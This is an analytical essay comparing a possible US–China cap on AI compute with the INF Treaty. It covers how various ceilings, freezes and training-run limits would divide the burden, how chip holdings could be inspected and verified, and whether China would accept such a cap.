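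Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Adding the median estimate for smuggling raises their share to about 8 percent. 何 reports that Epoch AI put the American share at about 75 percent at that time, which makes the American-to-Chinese ratio a little over nine to one, close to Parrack's. The ratio would be about 12 to one with the lowest estimate for smuggling and about six to one with the highest.

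Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this remote access at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Epoch AI's median figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents inside its borders at the end of 2025. A cap on the chips located in each country would exclude the rented ones, while a cap on the chips each country's companies use would count them against China. The rentals may not last. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the US government and American AI companies moved in November 2026 to block both smuggling and foreign rentals.

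*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) gives a much lower figure for China, putting its own production of AI compute at only around 4 percent of that of the United States. The figure probably comes from an Epoch AI forecast that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Measured in H100s, Huawei's output would be 3.8 percent of Nvidia's.

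But the forecast covers only two companies. A Taiwanese manufacturer makes Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia sells them around the world. Nvidia is also not the only American supplier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, which Google designs, that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 4 percent figure is a rough guide to how slowly China's compute would grow without imports, but it is little help in estimating how much China would have to cut.

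### Six rules applied to 90 and 10

Suppose the United States has 90 units of compute and China has 10. The table below applies the same kinds of rules as the missile example, in which a party gives up whatever it holds above the limit. It also adds a freeze and a ceiling above both countries' holdings.

| Rule | US cut | Chinese cut | US compute left | Chinese compute left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
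| Zero for each country | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A ceiling of 50 for each country | 40 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Each country gives up half | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Each country gives up 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| A freeze | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| A ceiling of 200 for each country | 0 | 0 | 90 | 10 |

A limit of zero, as in the INF Treaty, would make the American cut nine times as large as the Chinese one, whereas the Soviet cut under the 1987 treaty was 2.2 times the American one. A limit of zero would also close every AI data center in both countries, so it is useful here mainly as a comparison.

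Any ceiling between 10 and 90 units would require cuts only from the United States. At 50, the United States would have to give up 44 percent of its compute, while China could grow fivefold. This is more lopsided than the INF Treaty, which required both sides to destroy missiles. The result would be similar if the American lead were only six to one, since a ceiling of 50 would still require the United States to cut about 36 units and China none.

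The United States now has the larger holdings, as the Soviet Union did in the INF talks, so it would do better under the kinds of rules that Soviet negotiators used to propose. If each country gave up half, the United States would still make the larger cut, but it would keep its lead of nine to one. If each gave up 10 units, China would have nothing left and the United States would have 80. The Soviet offer of "equal reductions" in 1983 worked the same way.

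Under a freeze, neither side would have to destroy anything, and the ratio would stay at nine to one for as long as the freeze lasted. China would give up the chance to catch up. The value of that chance would depend on how likely China was to catch up without a freeze, just as the value of the planned American missiles in 1981 depended on how likely they were to be deployed. Forecasts differ on China's chances.

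Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031. Its assumptions about other regions leave a little under 70 percent for the United States, so the American lead over China would shrink to less than five to one. If that is right, a freeze would stop China from gaining a lot of ground. However, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030. If these two forecasts are right, the American lead could easily grow without a treaty, and a freeze would keep China from falling further behind.

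A freeze also looks different if the burden is measured by the units each country doesn't build. Epoch AI estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If both countries grew at that rate, the United States would have 234 units a year from now and China would have 26. A freeze would therefore prevent 144 units of growth in the United States and 16 in China, even though China would stay in second place.

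The ceiling of 200 would not constrain either country on the day of signature. At the same growth rate, the United States would reach it in about ten months and China in a little over three years. By the time China reached it, the United States would have had about 1,800 units without the ceiling. The United States would therefore have given up about 1,600 units of growth and China none, and the two countries would be level. A high ceiling thus has the same effect as a low one, only later, because China catches up while the United States is held at the limit.

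### Chips, operations or gigawatts

Unlike the INF Treaty's limit of zero, a compute ceiling above zero needs a unit of measurement, and some possible units favor the United States.

A limit on the number of chips would be the simplest to write. According to 何, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute, because it relies more on weaker chips. The gap in performance per chip is larger for new chips. Epoch AI's forecasts for 2026 imply that the average Huawei chip equals about 0.6 of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip about 3.9 H100s. If each country could add one million of its own chips, the United States would gain 6.6 times as much compute as China. Epoch AI expects that gap to reach about 17.5 to one per chip on paper by 2027.

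A freeze on chip numbers would be worse for China than a freeze on compute. Both countries could replace old chips with new ones, but the American replacements would be far more powerful unless China could buy them too.

A limit on electricity, in gigawatts, would have the same bias to a lesser degree, because Huawei's systems do less computing with the same power. For the same reason, China's 11 percent share in *Compute Forecast*, which is measured in gigawatts, is larger than its share would be if measured in operations.

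A limit in operations per second would treat strong and weak chips alike, but it would undercount chips built to run models. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes one such chip, the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export controls. Nvidia greatly reduced its arithmetic power, which matters most for training, and improved its memory, which matters more for running a finished model. A country could fill its data centers with such chips and use little of its allowance. Worldwide, capacity to run AI agents has already grown faster than computing capacity, 4.6-fold against 2.6-fold in the same year, according to Epoch AI.

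### Limits on research compute

A cap could also restrict how much of each country's chip capacity goes into research, without limiting the chips themselves. Parrack gives this as an example of pacing. Laboratories would use less compute to develop new AI but continue selling the AI they already have.

Suppose each country uses half its compute for research, 45 units in the United States and 5 in China. An equal research limit of 5 would take 40 units away from American researchers and none from Chinese ones. By that measure, the limit is as one-sided as a low ceiling on holdings. But the United States would not have to switch off any chips. It could use its other 85 units to run AI for businesses and the military, while China would have 5 for the same purposes. That ratio of 17 to one, which Parrack also reaches, is nearly twice the American advantage in total compute.

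The cap would also slow American research by a smaller proportion than it cut American compute. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, but that its research is only about 1.9 times as fast, because researchers can't split every problem into parallel experiments. On these figures, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so a ninefold cut, from 45 units to 5, would leave American research at about a third of its former speed.

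Parrack concludes that the United States can accept pacing without endangering its security. The argument takes for granted that slowing down is wise and considers only American security, so it gives no reason why China should want the arrangement. It also relies on export controls continuing to work. Still, the United States has more reason to accept a research limit than a ceiling on chip holdings, because under a research limit it would keep its chips and the income from them.

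An equal national limit has a problem that the missile treaty did not. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If Beijing put its 5 units into one project and three American companies shared theirs equally, the Chinese project would have three times the research compute of any American competitor. Negotiators could set the limit for each company instead, but then the United States would benefit from having more large developers, and China would probably want to limit how many companies could use the allowance.

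The chips would remain available for research if the agreement collapsed. Data centers that serve customers can quickly switch to running experiments, apart from some differences in equipment, so the United States could return to 45 units of research much faster than it could rebuild dismantled data centers. That would make the limit less risky for the United States but also less reassuring to China. Inspectors would also have the difficult job of telling research from ordinary use.

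### Limits on single training runs

Proposals for an international limit on training are older than the current discussion of pacing. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty with a global compute cap, which would ban the development of AI systems that needed more than an agreed amount. The 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets its ban at 10^24 operations.

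Both countries already have models trained with more compute than that limit allows. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and that of the American model gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The agreement would prohibit both developers from repeating those training runs.

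A limit this low would make the American lead in chips much less useful for training. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a well-organized training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about a month. China has more than a million. The United States could do more permitted runs at once, but it couldn't use its extra chips to train a larger model than China could.

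The United States would therefore give up more in relative terms, even though the ban would stop the largest projects in both countries. One drawback listed in the draft is that the ban "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The size of that loss depends on how long the lead is. The draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

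A higher limit would fall more clearly on the United States. A run of 10^26 operations would need about 100,000 H100s for a month, and China has fewer sites on that scale than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has roughly 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee. More Chinese developers than American ones would be unable to reach a limit of 10^26, as with the ceiling of 200 in the worked example.

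But a leading model does not always need a run that large. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, so a treaty that banned only runs above 10^26 would have allowed it.

Limits on run size also loosen over time, because developers keep finding better algorithms and need less compute to reach the same capability. The faster research advances, the faster the limits loosen. DeepSeek-R1, which the draft counts among the near-frontier models of 2025, used only about a fifth as much compute as GPT-4. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves every year. After three years, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 8 × 10^24 today, and a developer could legally train a model better than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B under the same treaty limit.

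The cap could also loosen at different speeds for the two countries. Researchers with more compute can test more ideas, so the United States might be the first to find ways to do more within the limit. It would keep this advantage only if it could keep its methods secret, and Parrack warns that American laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against theft by a foreign government. If the methods leaked quickly, American companies would pay for most of the experiments and both countries would benefit.

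The draft tries to solve the problem by restricting research on better algorithms as well as training, and by letting the coalition change the thresholds later. A research ban would intrude more on universities and companies than a limit on large data centers. Lowering a threshold would be easier to write down, but it would reopen the argument over which country was giving up more.

### How the burden would move after signature

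Through the INF Treaty's data exchange, each side learned almost exactly how many missiles the other would have to destroy. The counted stock could not grow afterwards, and the destruction that inspectors witnessed was permanent. A compute cap, by contrast, would apply to computing capacity that both countries were still building.

At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, more than 60 percent of the world's AI compute is less than a year old, so the choice of baseline date would matter a great deal. The INF Treaty entered into force seven months after its baseline date. In seven months at the present rate, the United States in the worked example would go from 90 units to about 157, and China from 10 to about 17. A freeze at the later date would let both keep the added compute, which would give them a reason to buy as many chips as possible during the talks. The Soviet Union could also deploy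 missiles during the INF talks, but under a limit of zero it then had to destroy them.

Easing chip export controls could shift the burden even faster. Export rules announced in January 2026 could give Chinese companies access to 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to TIME. An H200 has about the same arithmetic power as an H100, so this would roughly equal everything Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considers the export of three million H200s from the United States to China in 2026. That would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, and more than one and a half times what Epoch AI's median figures imply it had at the end of 2025.

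How relief affects the burden depends on the rule. Under a ceiling of 50, the United States would still have to cut 40 units, but China would reach the ceiling sooner. Under a freeze, relief would require an exception letting China add chips while the United States added none. If the exception covered 40 units, the American lead would fall from nine to one to less than two to one. The freeze would then mainly limit the United States rather than hold China in second place.

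Washington would keep some control over this because it could stop future sales, although it could not easily recover chips already delivered. It might also tie the relief to China's own progress. Rhodium Group describes a "sliding scale" policy, under which the United States allows sales of better chips as Huawei's improve, so that Nvidia can keep competing for Chinese customers. This policy rewards China for developing its own chips, since each advance gives it reason to expect better American ones as well. Combined with a ceiling on holdings, it would let China approach the limit through both domestic production and imports.

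Better algorithms would also change how much work a cap on holdings allowed, but not how many chips either country had to give up. If each unit of compute became twice as productive, a ceiling of 50 would allow the United States to do what now takes 100 units, and China's 10 units would do the work of 20. The ratio would stay at five to one, so the United States would keep its full advantage in uses where quantity matters, such as running large numbers of AI workers.

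The result is different if what matters is whether a country can build a particular dangerous system at all. Suppose doing so takes 15 units today, so only the United States could build it. After one doubling in productivity, China could build it with the 10 units it already had, and neither country would have broken the cap. To keep preventing such a system, the parties would have to lower the cap below China's holdings, requiring China to make cuts it had not faced when it signed.

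## Equal inspection rights at missile plants and data centers

A compute cap would achieve little unless each government could check that the other was complying. The INF Treaty gave the United States and the Soviet Union identical inspection rights, but these rights, like the limit of zero on the missiles the treaty covered, affected the two countries unequally. The Soviet Union had to open about four times as many sites as the United States, but the United States had to let Soviet officers watch the gates of a private factory in Utah, even though the factory posed no particular risk to the treaty.

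### How the two sides checked each other

Each side first declared how many missiles and launchers it had at every base and support site as of 1 November 1987. It updated the figures a month after the treaty took effect and then every six months. It also had to give 30 days' notice before it began destroying missiles.

In July and August 1988, inspectors visited the declared sites to check whether the reported numbers were right. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), the official history of the US inspection agency, counts 130 sites on the Soviet side, in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and 31 on the American side, in the United States and five West European countries. Harahan writes that the Soviet side had more sites because the Soviet Union had more missiles and spread them over many small bases, while the United States kept its own at a few large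 ones.

According to Richter, these "baseline" visits generally confirmed the declared figures. In February 1988 Pentagon officials had been arguing over whether the Soviet Union had more SS-20s than the 650 it had declared, according to a newspaper article among the CIA's declassified documents. Inspectors could confirm the 650 at the declared sites but could not prove there were no others elsewhere.

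Inspectors also watched crews blow up, burn, crush or cut apart the missiles. Each side could make up to 185 short-notice visits to current and former missile sites, with 20 a year allowed for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. The visiting team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival but named the site only after landing. The host country then had nine hours to take the team there.

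| | Soviet sites | US sites |
|---|---|---|
| Sites open to inspection | 130 | 31 |
| Baseline inspections, summer 1988 | 129 | 31 |
| On-site inspections of all kinds by May 1991 | More than 400 | 230 |
| Short-notice visits allowed each year until 1991 | 20 | 20 |
| Share of sites that a year's visits could cover | 15% | 65% |

The equal quota of visits worked against the United States. Soviet inspectors could visit about two thirds of the American sites in a year, while American inspectors could visit fewer than one in six of the Soviet sites. These figures slightly understate both shares because the quota did not apply to production and elimination sites. An equal number of visits therefore puts the side with fewer sites under closer scrutiny, whereas a right to inspect every site places a heavier burden on the side with more.

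Nobody had tried inspections on this scale before. Harahan compares them with those under the Stockholm Document of 1986, which let 35 countries send inspectors to one another's large military exercises. The 35 countries carried out five inspections in total in 1987. The INF Treaty allowed the two superpowers more than 340 in its first year. American planners initially expected to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

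### Washington's second thoughts

The United States had been proposing on-site inspections for more than 30 years, usually against Soviet resistance. By the summer of 1987 the Soviets were demanding access to places that Western governments wanted to keep closed, and Washington began to scale back its own inspection demands. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported in August that Reagan had approved a proposal to drop the American demand for continuous inspection of Soviet missile plants. The proposal would also have sharply limited short-notice visits to places where one side suspected a violation.

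The main objections came from American intelligence agencies and European allies. The CIA, the National Security Agency and others did not want Soviet inspectors near intelligence equipment or nuclear weapon technology. Britain and West Germany were worried about their own military bases.

The final treaty allowed short-notice visits only to specified locations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*, an official explanation of the treaty, says this limit was meant to protect other American and allied forces and sensitive intelligence and defense facilities.

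In a speech a week after the signing, Paul Nitze, by then a senior arms control adviser, said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee against hidden missiles. But he said that giving Soviet inspectors the same right was "not in our own interests". He defended the treaty by a lower standard, which the administration called effective verification. Under that standard, the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. Nitze argued that a few hidden missiles would not be militarily significant, because the Soviet army could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without being noticed.

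### Votkinsk and Magna

Despite the August proposal, the treaty put permanent monitors at a Soviet missile plant. The likely reason is that the banned SS-20 and the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile, had practically the same first stage, the section that lifts a missile off the ground. According to the Brookings history, the Soviet side disclosed this similarity only in the final weeks of the talks. Both missiles came from the same plant in Votkinsk, a closed city in the Ural region.

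The Soviet Union had stopped making the SS-20 but intended to keep making the SS-25. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles traveled in similar canisters and railcars. They were easier to tell apart on the inside because the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and the SS-25's second stage was 20 centimeters longer.

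The treaty therefore let up to 30 American inspectors live next to the plant and watch its exits day and night for up to 13 years. They could not go inside, but they could weigh, measure and X-ray railcars big enough to carry a banned missile, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened. General Roland Lajoie, the first head of the US inspection agency, says in the National Academies Press' *A Status Report on INF Inspections* that the American side particularly insisted on this kind of monitoring.

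Moscow insisted on what the Brookings history calls "optical equality", or arrangements that looked the same on both sides. It wanted monitors at an American plant too, and the two governments settled on Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah. The plant had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until June 1987, but it made no permitted missile that inspectors might confuse with a banned one.

The negotiators wrote this into the treaty as a general rule. A party that assembled missiles resembling a banned type had to accept monitors at the assembly plant, and a party that did not had to accept them at a former INF missile factory. The Soviet Union assembled such missiles at a factory in the Urals. If it went a full year without doing so, after the treaty's second year, both countries would lose their monitoring rights, and Soviet inspectors could no longer stay in Utah.

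The Magna plant, which was still working for other customers, became the only American defense plant ever under continuous Soviet inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Preparations included a double fence nine feet high and two miles long, a special exit road and security training for every employee. Between 400 and 500 vehicles went in and out each week. Soviet inspectors checked the larger loads with a tape measure and a fixed rod to see whether they were as big as a Pershing II first stage.

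The two sides used the same rights differently. The Americans installed an X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, while the Soviets chose not to have one at Magna, Utah, and relied on scales. The scanner was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the first inspectors arrived. Soviet officials then questioned how it stored data and whether it was safe, and for several days in March they refused to let three railcars go through it. The US secretary of state, James Baker, formally complained, and experts from both countries settled the dispute in five days of meetings. Because the rights were reciprocal, an argument at one plant could also affect the other, and Soviet officials at Votkinsk often raised the treatment of their colleagues in Utah.

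Equal inspection rights seem to have given the United States far more than they took from it. It accepted some disruption at one private factory, in Magna, and the Soviet Union paid for its own inspectors' housing, a $1.6 million complex. In return, a very secretive government let American inspectors live outside Votkinsk, one of its most important missile plants. The Brookings history credits the verification terms with securing the political support the treaty needed in the Senate. We can't know whether Moscow would have opened Votkinsk without getting access to Magna, but it seems unlikely, because Moscow consistently asked for equal treatment.

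### Counting chips

In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Mark Daley (2026) describes what similar checks might look like for AI. Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep records that they could not alter undetected. A joint secretariat would compare reports of chip use with national chip inventories and ask for access to a site if something looked wrong. The agreement would provide warning without limiting anyone's compute, but a cap would need much the same system.

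The chip inventory would correspond to the 1987 data exchange. It would be much harder to compile, because the INF Treaty covered fewer than 2,700 missiles, while Nvidia alone makes millions of AI chips a year. The starting figures are also far less certain. The Pentagon's argument over the SS-20 concerned one type of missile, and the Soviet Union had already declared its numbers. The high estimate of the computing power smuggled into China is more than five times the low one, and even the Chinese government may not know the true figure.

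The INF inspectors also had an easier job because the treaty banned the missiles completely, so after 1991 a single INF missile anywhere in either arsenal would have been a violation. Under a ceiling or a freeze on compute, finding a chip would not prove a violation unless the inspectors also knew the total. Nitze said that START, the later treaty on strategic weapons, needed stricter inspection than the INF Treaty because it would limit weapons without banning them.

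The START negotiators agreed to count each type of bomber as carrying a fixed number of cruise missiles, because the actual number could vary. A compute treaty could likewise assign each type of chip a fixed amount of computing power, however its owner used it. Inspectors would not have to measure every machine, but the negotiators would have to agree on the values. Nitze warned that an agreement could look equal and be "anything but" if its counting rules favored the weapons one side had more of.

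Checks on how chips are used would be closer to the monitoring at Votkinsk, where a plant that had made a banned product was still making a similar permitted one. There, 20 centimeters of steel helped to distinguish the two. A data center doing forbidden research can use the same chips as one answering customers' questions, so the difference is in the calculations they run. Nitze's argument about hidden missiles would also be less reassuring for chips, which don't need flight tests or trained troops. However, Daley points out that large data centers and their power supplies are easy to spot.

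### Which side would open more

If inspectors could visit every declared site, the United States would probably have to open more sites to inspection than China, because it has several times as much compute. The difference in the number of sites might be smaller than the difference in compute, because American compute seems to be concentrated in larger data centers.

Suppose again that the United States has 90 units of compute and China 10, and that an average American site holds three units and an average Chinese site one. The United States would open 30 sites to inspection and China 10. If each country could make only ten visits a year, American inspectors could see every Chinese site, while Chinese inspectors could see a third of the American ones. An equal quota would therefore put China under closer scrutiny, just as an equal quota put the United States under closer scrutiny in 1988.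 China would have reason to ask for access to every site, and the United States would have reason to ask for equal numbers of visits.

The kind of cap would matter too. Under a low ceiling, Chinese inspectors would presumably watch the United States dismantle computing capacity. Under a freeze, inspectors would mainly look for new chips. They might want to monitor chip factories, but Moscow's kind of symmetry would be hard to arrange there. Huawei's chips come largely from factories in China, while a Taiwanese manufacturer makes Nvidia's. The obvious counterpart to a Chinese factory would be in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own territory and which would not be a party to the treaty.

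Other countries would have to agree to inspections too. In 1987 the United States needed consent from the five NATO countries that hosted its missiles, and the Soviet Union needed it from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Chinese companies rent a lot of computing power abroad, and Daley writes that a real agreement would depend on the countries where the chips are located.

### Whose secrets inspectors would see

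Most INF sites were military, but most large American data centers belong to private companies, so most would be in the same awkward position as the Hercules plant. Inspectors who checked how the chips were being used might learn how a laboratory trains its models, or see its customers' data. American laboratories are ahead, so the methods they would risk revealing are probably more valuable.

China would have more to lose from declaring its chips. Company filings and outside estimates already give a fair picture of American compute, but nobody outside China has a reliable count of Chinese holdings. A full inventory would show the United States how many chips had got past its export controls. It could also reveal the capacity of state and military facilities. Both governments could therefore accept the same inspection rules but worry about different parts of them.

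Baker (2023) argued in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that such worries were manageable. The superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, so governments could presumably disclose the locations of data centers. This is persuasive, especially since outside researchers already identify many large data centers. Secrets inside the buildings are harder to protect. Baker's optimism depends on developing ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, at an acceptable cost. Daley mentions chips that could use cryptography to confirm how they were used without revealing the details of a training run. Inspectors could then check compliance without seeing those details, roughly as the Americans at Votkinsk did without entering the plant.

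Daley is less confident that better technology will solve the problem. He draws on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses. AI could make this worse, because better analysis of the same records would reveal more about everything else as well as catch more violations. Governments might then want to hand over less, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use the added uncertainty to demand further inspections.

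His historical example is the 1963 negotiation over a nuclear test ban, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Scientists could not say which number was right, because the answer depended on how much uncertainty each government would tolerate. The two sides eventually left underground tests, the kind that needed inspections, out of the treaty.

Panda and James McKeon (2026), who both have experience in nuclear weapons policy, also think in *Trust, but P(verify)* that politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification and will probably be the main obstacle for AI. They complain that people working on AI often mix up two models of verification. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's civilian nuclear programs stay civilian, while treaties like the INF Treaty let governments check each other's compliance with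 an agreed limit. A compute cap would need some of both, since it would be a bargain between two rivals about machines that mostly do civilian work.

None of these specialists thinks the nuclear precedent shows a deal is possible. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", meaning that negotiators can learn from arms control how to design inspections, but it cannot give two governments a shared interest in restraint. A country that expected a lead in AI to become permanent would have little reason to warn its rival about its next training run.

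Baker found that the strongest nuclear verification systems, including the INF Treaty's, had no known major failures. Russia's 9M729 missile makes that record look less reassuring, although the treaty's inspections had ended before Russia began testing it. Russia had been testing the missile for six years when the United States publicly accused it of violating the treaty. A similar delay would be much more serious in AI, where a country can complete a large training run in a few months.

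Baker's more practical lesson is that every strong verification system grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers accepted inspections of INF missiles before inspections of intercontinental missiles, which mattered more to both. An agreement to declare large training runs, like the one Daley describes, could be a similar first step toward a compute cap. Panda and McKeon recommend doing the technical work now, even if a treaty looks unlikely, and propose an exchange between verification experts.

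## Whether China would accept a cap that binds it more

Several kinds of cap would mainly constrain China if it expects to catch up. A freeze on compute or on the number of chips would hold it far behind the United States. If both countries agreed to slow their research by the same percentage, the United States would stay ahead.

Neither government has publicly proposed such a cap, so the evidence about how Beijing would respond is indirect. It comes from past treaties, China's record on arms control, what Chinese officials have said about AI, and what China did when the United States offered it chips.

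### McGuire's parity rule

Chris McGuire wrote in a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations that American laboratories are six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones and that China still believes it can overtake them. He thinks both governments want to reduce the dangers of AI but care more about leading.

He then argues that every two-country agreement on strategic arms came either when the countries were at parity or after one of them had concluded that it could not win and was better off accepting a disadvantage. He finds no case of a treaty holding back the trailing state before that state thought it had lost. He concludes that a deal on AI is "exceedingly unlikely" for now, and that Washington should first convince Beijing that China cannot catch up.

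In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, McGuire proposes closing the routes by which Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle American chips, or use American tools to make their own. He estimates that this could lengthen the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He would let Washington talk to Beijing in the meantime, but only about safety, not export controls.

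He sets that last condition because of what happened in 2024 at the only official AI dialogue under President Joe Biden. The United States sent technical experts to describe shared risks, while China sent diplomats, who complained about the controls on chips.

The May article describes a second way a longer lead might produce a deal. If China saw American AI as a serious danger to its security, it might welcome talks that put even modest limits on the United States. Its motive would be closer to the Soviet fear of the Pershing II than to that of a government that has given up and signs because it has little left to lose, so it would want the United States to accept limits too.

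### The rule against the treaties

Three treaties on McGuire's list, SALT II, START and New START, set identical limits on strategic nuclear weapons. They fit his rule if parity means rough equality in the weapons themselves, but less well if it means overall strength. The Soviet Union signed START in July 1991, five months before it dissolved, and Russia signed New START in 2010 with an economy about a tenth the size of the American one. A much weaker country can evidently sign an equal limit if it is level with the other side in the thing being limited, but China is not level with the United States in compute.

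The test ban of 1963 is the hardest case for the rule. The United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, which had certainly not given up trying to catch up and reached parity within about a decade. McGuire's explanation is that both countries had already carried out a great many tests. Another is that the treaty still allowed underground tests, so the Soviet Union could sign it and keep catching up.

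That suggests a looser rule, under which a trailing country may accept an equal limit if the limit leaves it room to close the gap. Under this rule, China might accept a high limit on single training runs but would reject a freeze.

McGuire himself gives a further reason for the 1963 treaty in the May article. He points out that US–Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that the test ban and a hotline agreement followed within nine months. Fear of a shared disaster is a third route to an agreement, and the September rule leaves it out. McGuire thinks it would be irresponsible to wait for such a crisis, and adds that no Chinese leader has been through anything similar.

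In SALT I the United States accepted a freeze that left it with fewer missiles than the Soviet Union, because it was ahead in warheads. China would need some comparable advantage to offset a compute freeze. One is hard to find in AI hardware, since China is behind in both the chips it has and the chips it can make.

McGuire says the United States gave up its technological lead in missile defense under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because the Soviet Union could always build enough cheap missiles to overwhelm any system. Each side would remain vulnerable whatever it spent. Mark Daley warns in War on the Rocks that AI may offer no such basis for restraint, because the winner of the race might gain a lasting monopoly. If Chinese leaders believe that, they would see a freeze as conceding the monopoly.

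The remaining case, the INF Treaty, is the list's main example of a trailing country accepting a clearly worse result, so the second half of McGuire's rule depends heavily on it. But the Soviet records fit a leader who feared the cost of the next round of the arms race better than one who thought he had already lost. The treaty also removed an American missile that Moscow feared and left Moscow with strategic forces that could still deter an attack.

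On that reading, China could sign without first giving up the race, but it would have to get something it wanted and feel safe without the compute it gave up. Its nuclear weapons might provide some of that safety, unless it thought American AI could help find or disable them.

Lengthening the lead would also take time, and both countries' models would become more dangerous while Washington waited for Beijing to lose hope of catching up. A widening gap might lead China to smuggle more chips and steal more research. Still, McGuire is probably right that China will resist a freeze while it thinks it has a good chance of succeeding.

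### Throttling as a bargaining threat

Goldstein and Salib also start from China's refusal to accept permanent second place, but they want to bargain now. They sum up their plan as "Trade Throttling for Pacing". The United States would use the threat of throttling China's AI development to obtain a slowdown on both sides. The most obvious way to throttle that development is to restrict China's access to American chips.

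Both plans could involve the same export controls, but for different purposes. McGuire would tighten the controls whatever China did and keep them out of the talks. Threatening to tighten them to get a deal works only if Washington is willing to hold off once China agrees.

NATO's dual-track decision of 1979 combined an offer to negotiate limits on intermediate-range missiles with a threat to deploy American ones if talks failed. Moscow took years to accept the offer even after the missiles arrived. If Beijing doubted American resolve in the same way, the United States might have to restrict China's access to compute before it could negotiate a cap.

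A simple wager shows how much pressure a freeze would need. Suppose Beijing cares only about its share of the two countries' combined compute, which is 10 percent in the worked example of 90 units and 10. Without a deal, it expects either to draw level, with 50 percent, or to fall back to 5 percent. If *p* is the chance it gives itself of drawing level, its expected share in percent is:

50*p* + 5(1 − *p*)

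A freeze would fix China's share at 10 percent, which is better than the wager only if *p* is below about 11 percent. The table compares this freeze with one backed by throttling, which would lower China's share to 2 percent if China failed to catch up, and with two that include chip relief, meaning looser export controls in return for Chinese commitments.

| Terms | China's share under the deal | China's share if it fails to catch up without a deal | China prefers the deal if *p* is below |
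|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 10% | 5% | 11% |
| Freeze, with the threat of throttling | 10% | 2% | 17% |
| Freeze, with 10 extra units for China | 18% | 5% | 29% |
| Freeze, with 40 extra units for China | 36% | 5% | 68% |

Making failure worse for China would do little to persuade it to accept a freeze. Even if failure under throttling left China with no compute at all, Beijing would prefer a plain freeze only if it put its chances of success below 20 percent. Throttling would have to work mainly by lowering those chances, *p*, as McGuire hopes. Offering China a better deal has a larger effect, but it also shrinks the American lead that a plain freeze would preserve.

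The wager leaves out that China would gain some safety from slower AI development, which should make it more willing to sign. It also leaves out that China might value first place far more than its share of compute suggests, which would make it less willing.

### China's refusals on missiles and warheads

China has turned down equal limits before, both where it was ahead and where it was behind.

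China was ahead in the kind of ground-launched missiles that the INF Treaty banned. Admiral Harry Harris, then head of US forces in the Pacific, told Congress in 2017 that about 95 percent of China's land-based missiles would have violated the treaty if China had been a member. After President Trump announced the American withdrawal in 2018, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, urged China to join a wider agreement. Yang Jiechi, China's most senior diplomat, refused at the Munich Security Conference in February 2019.

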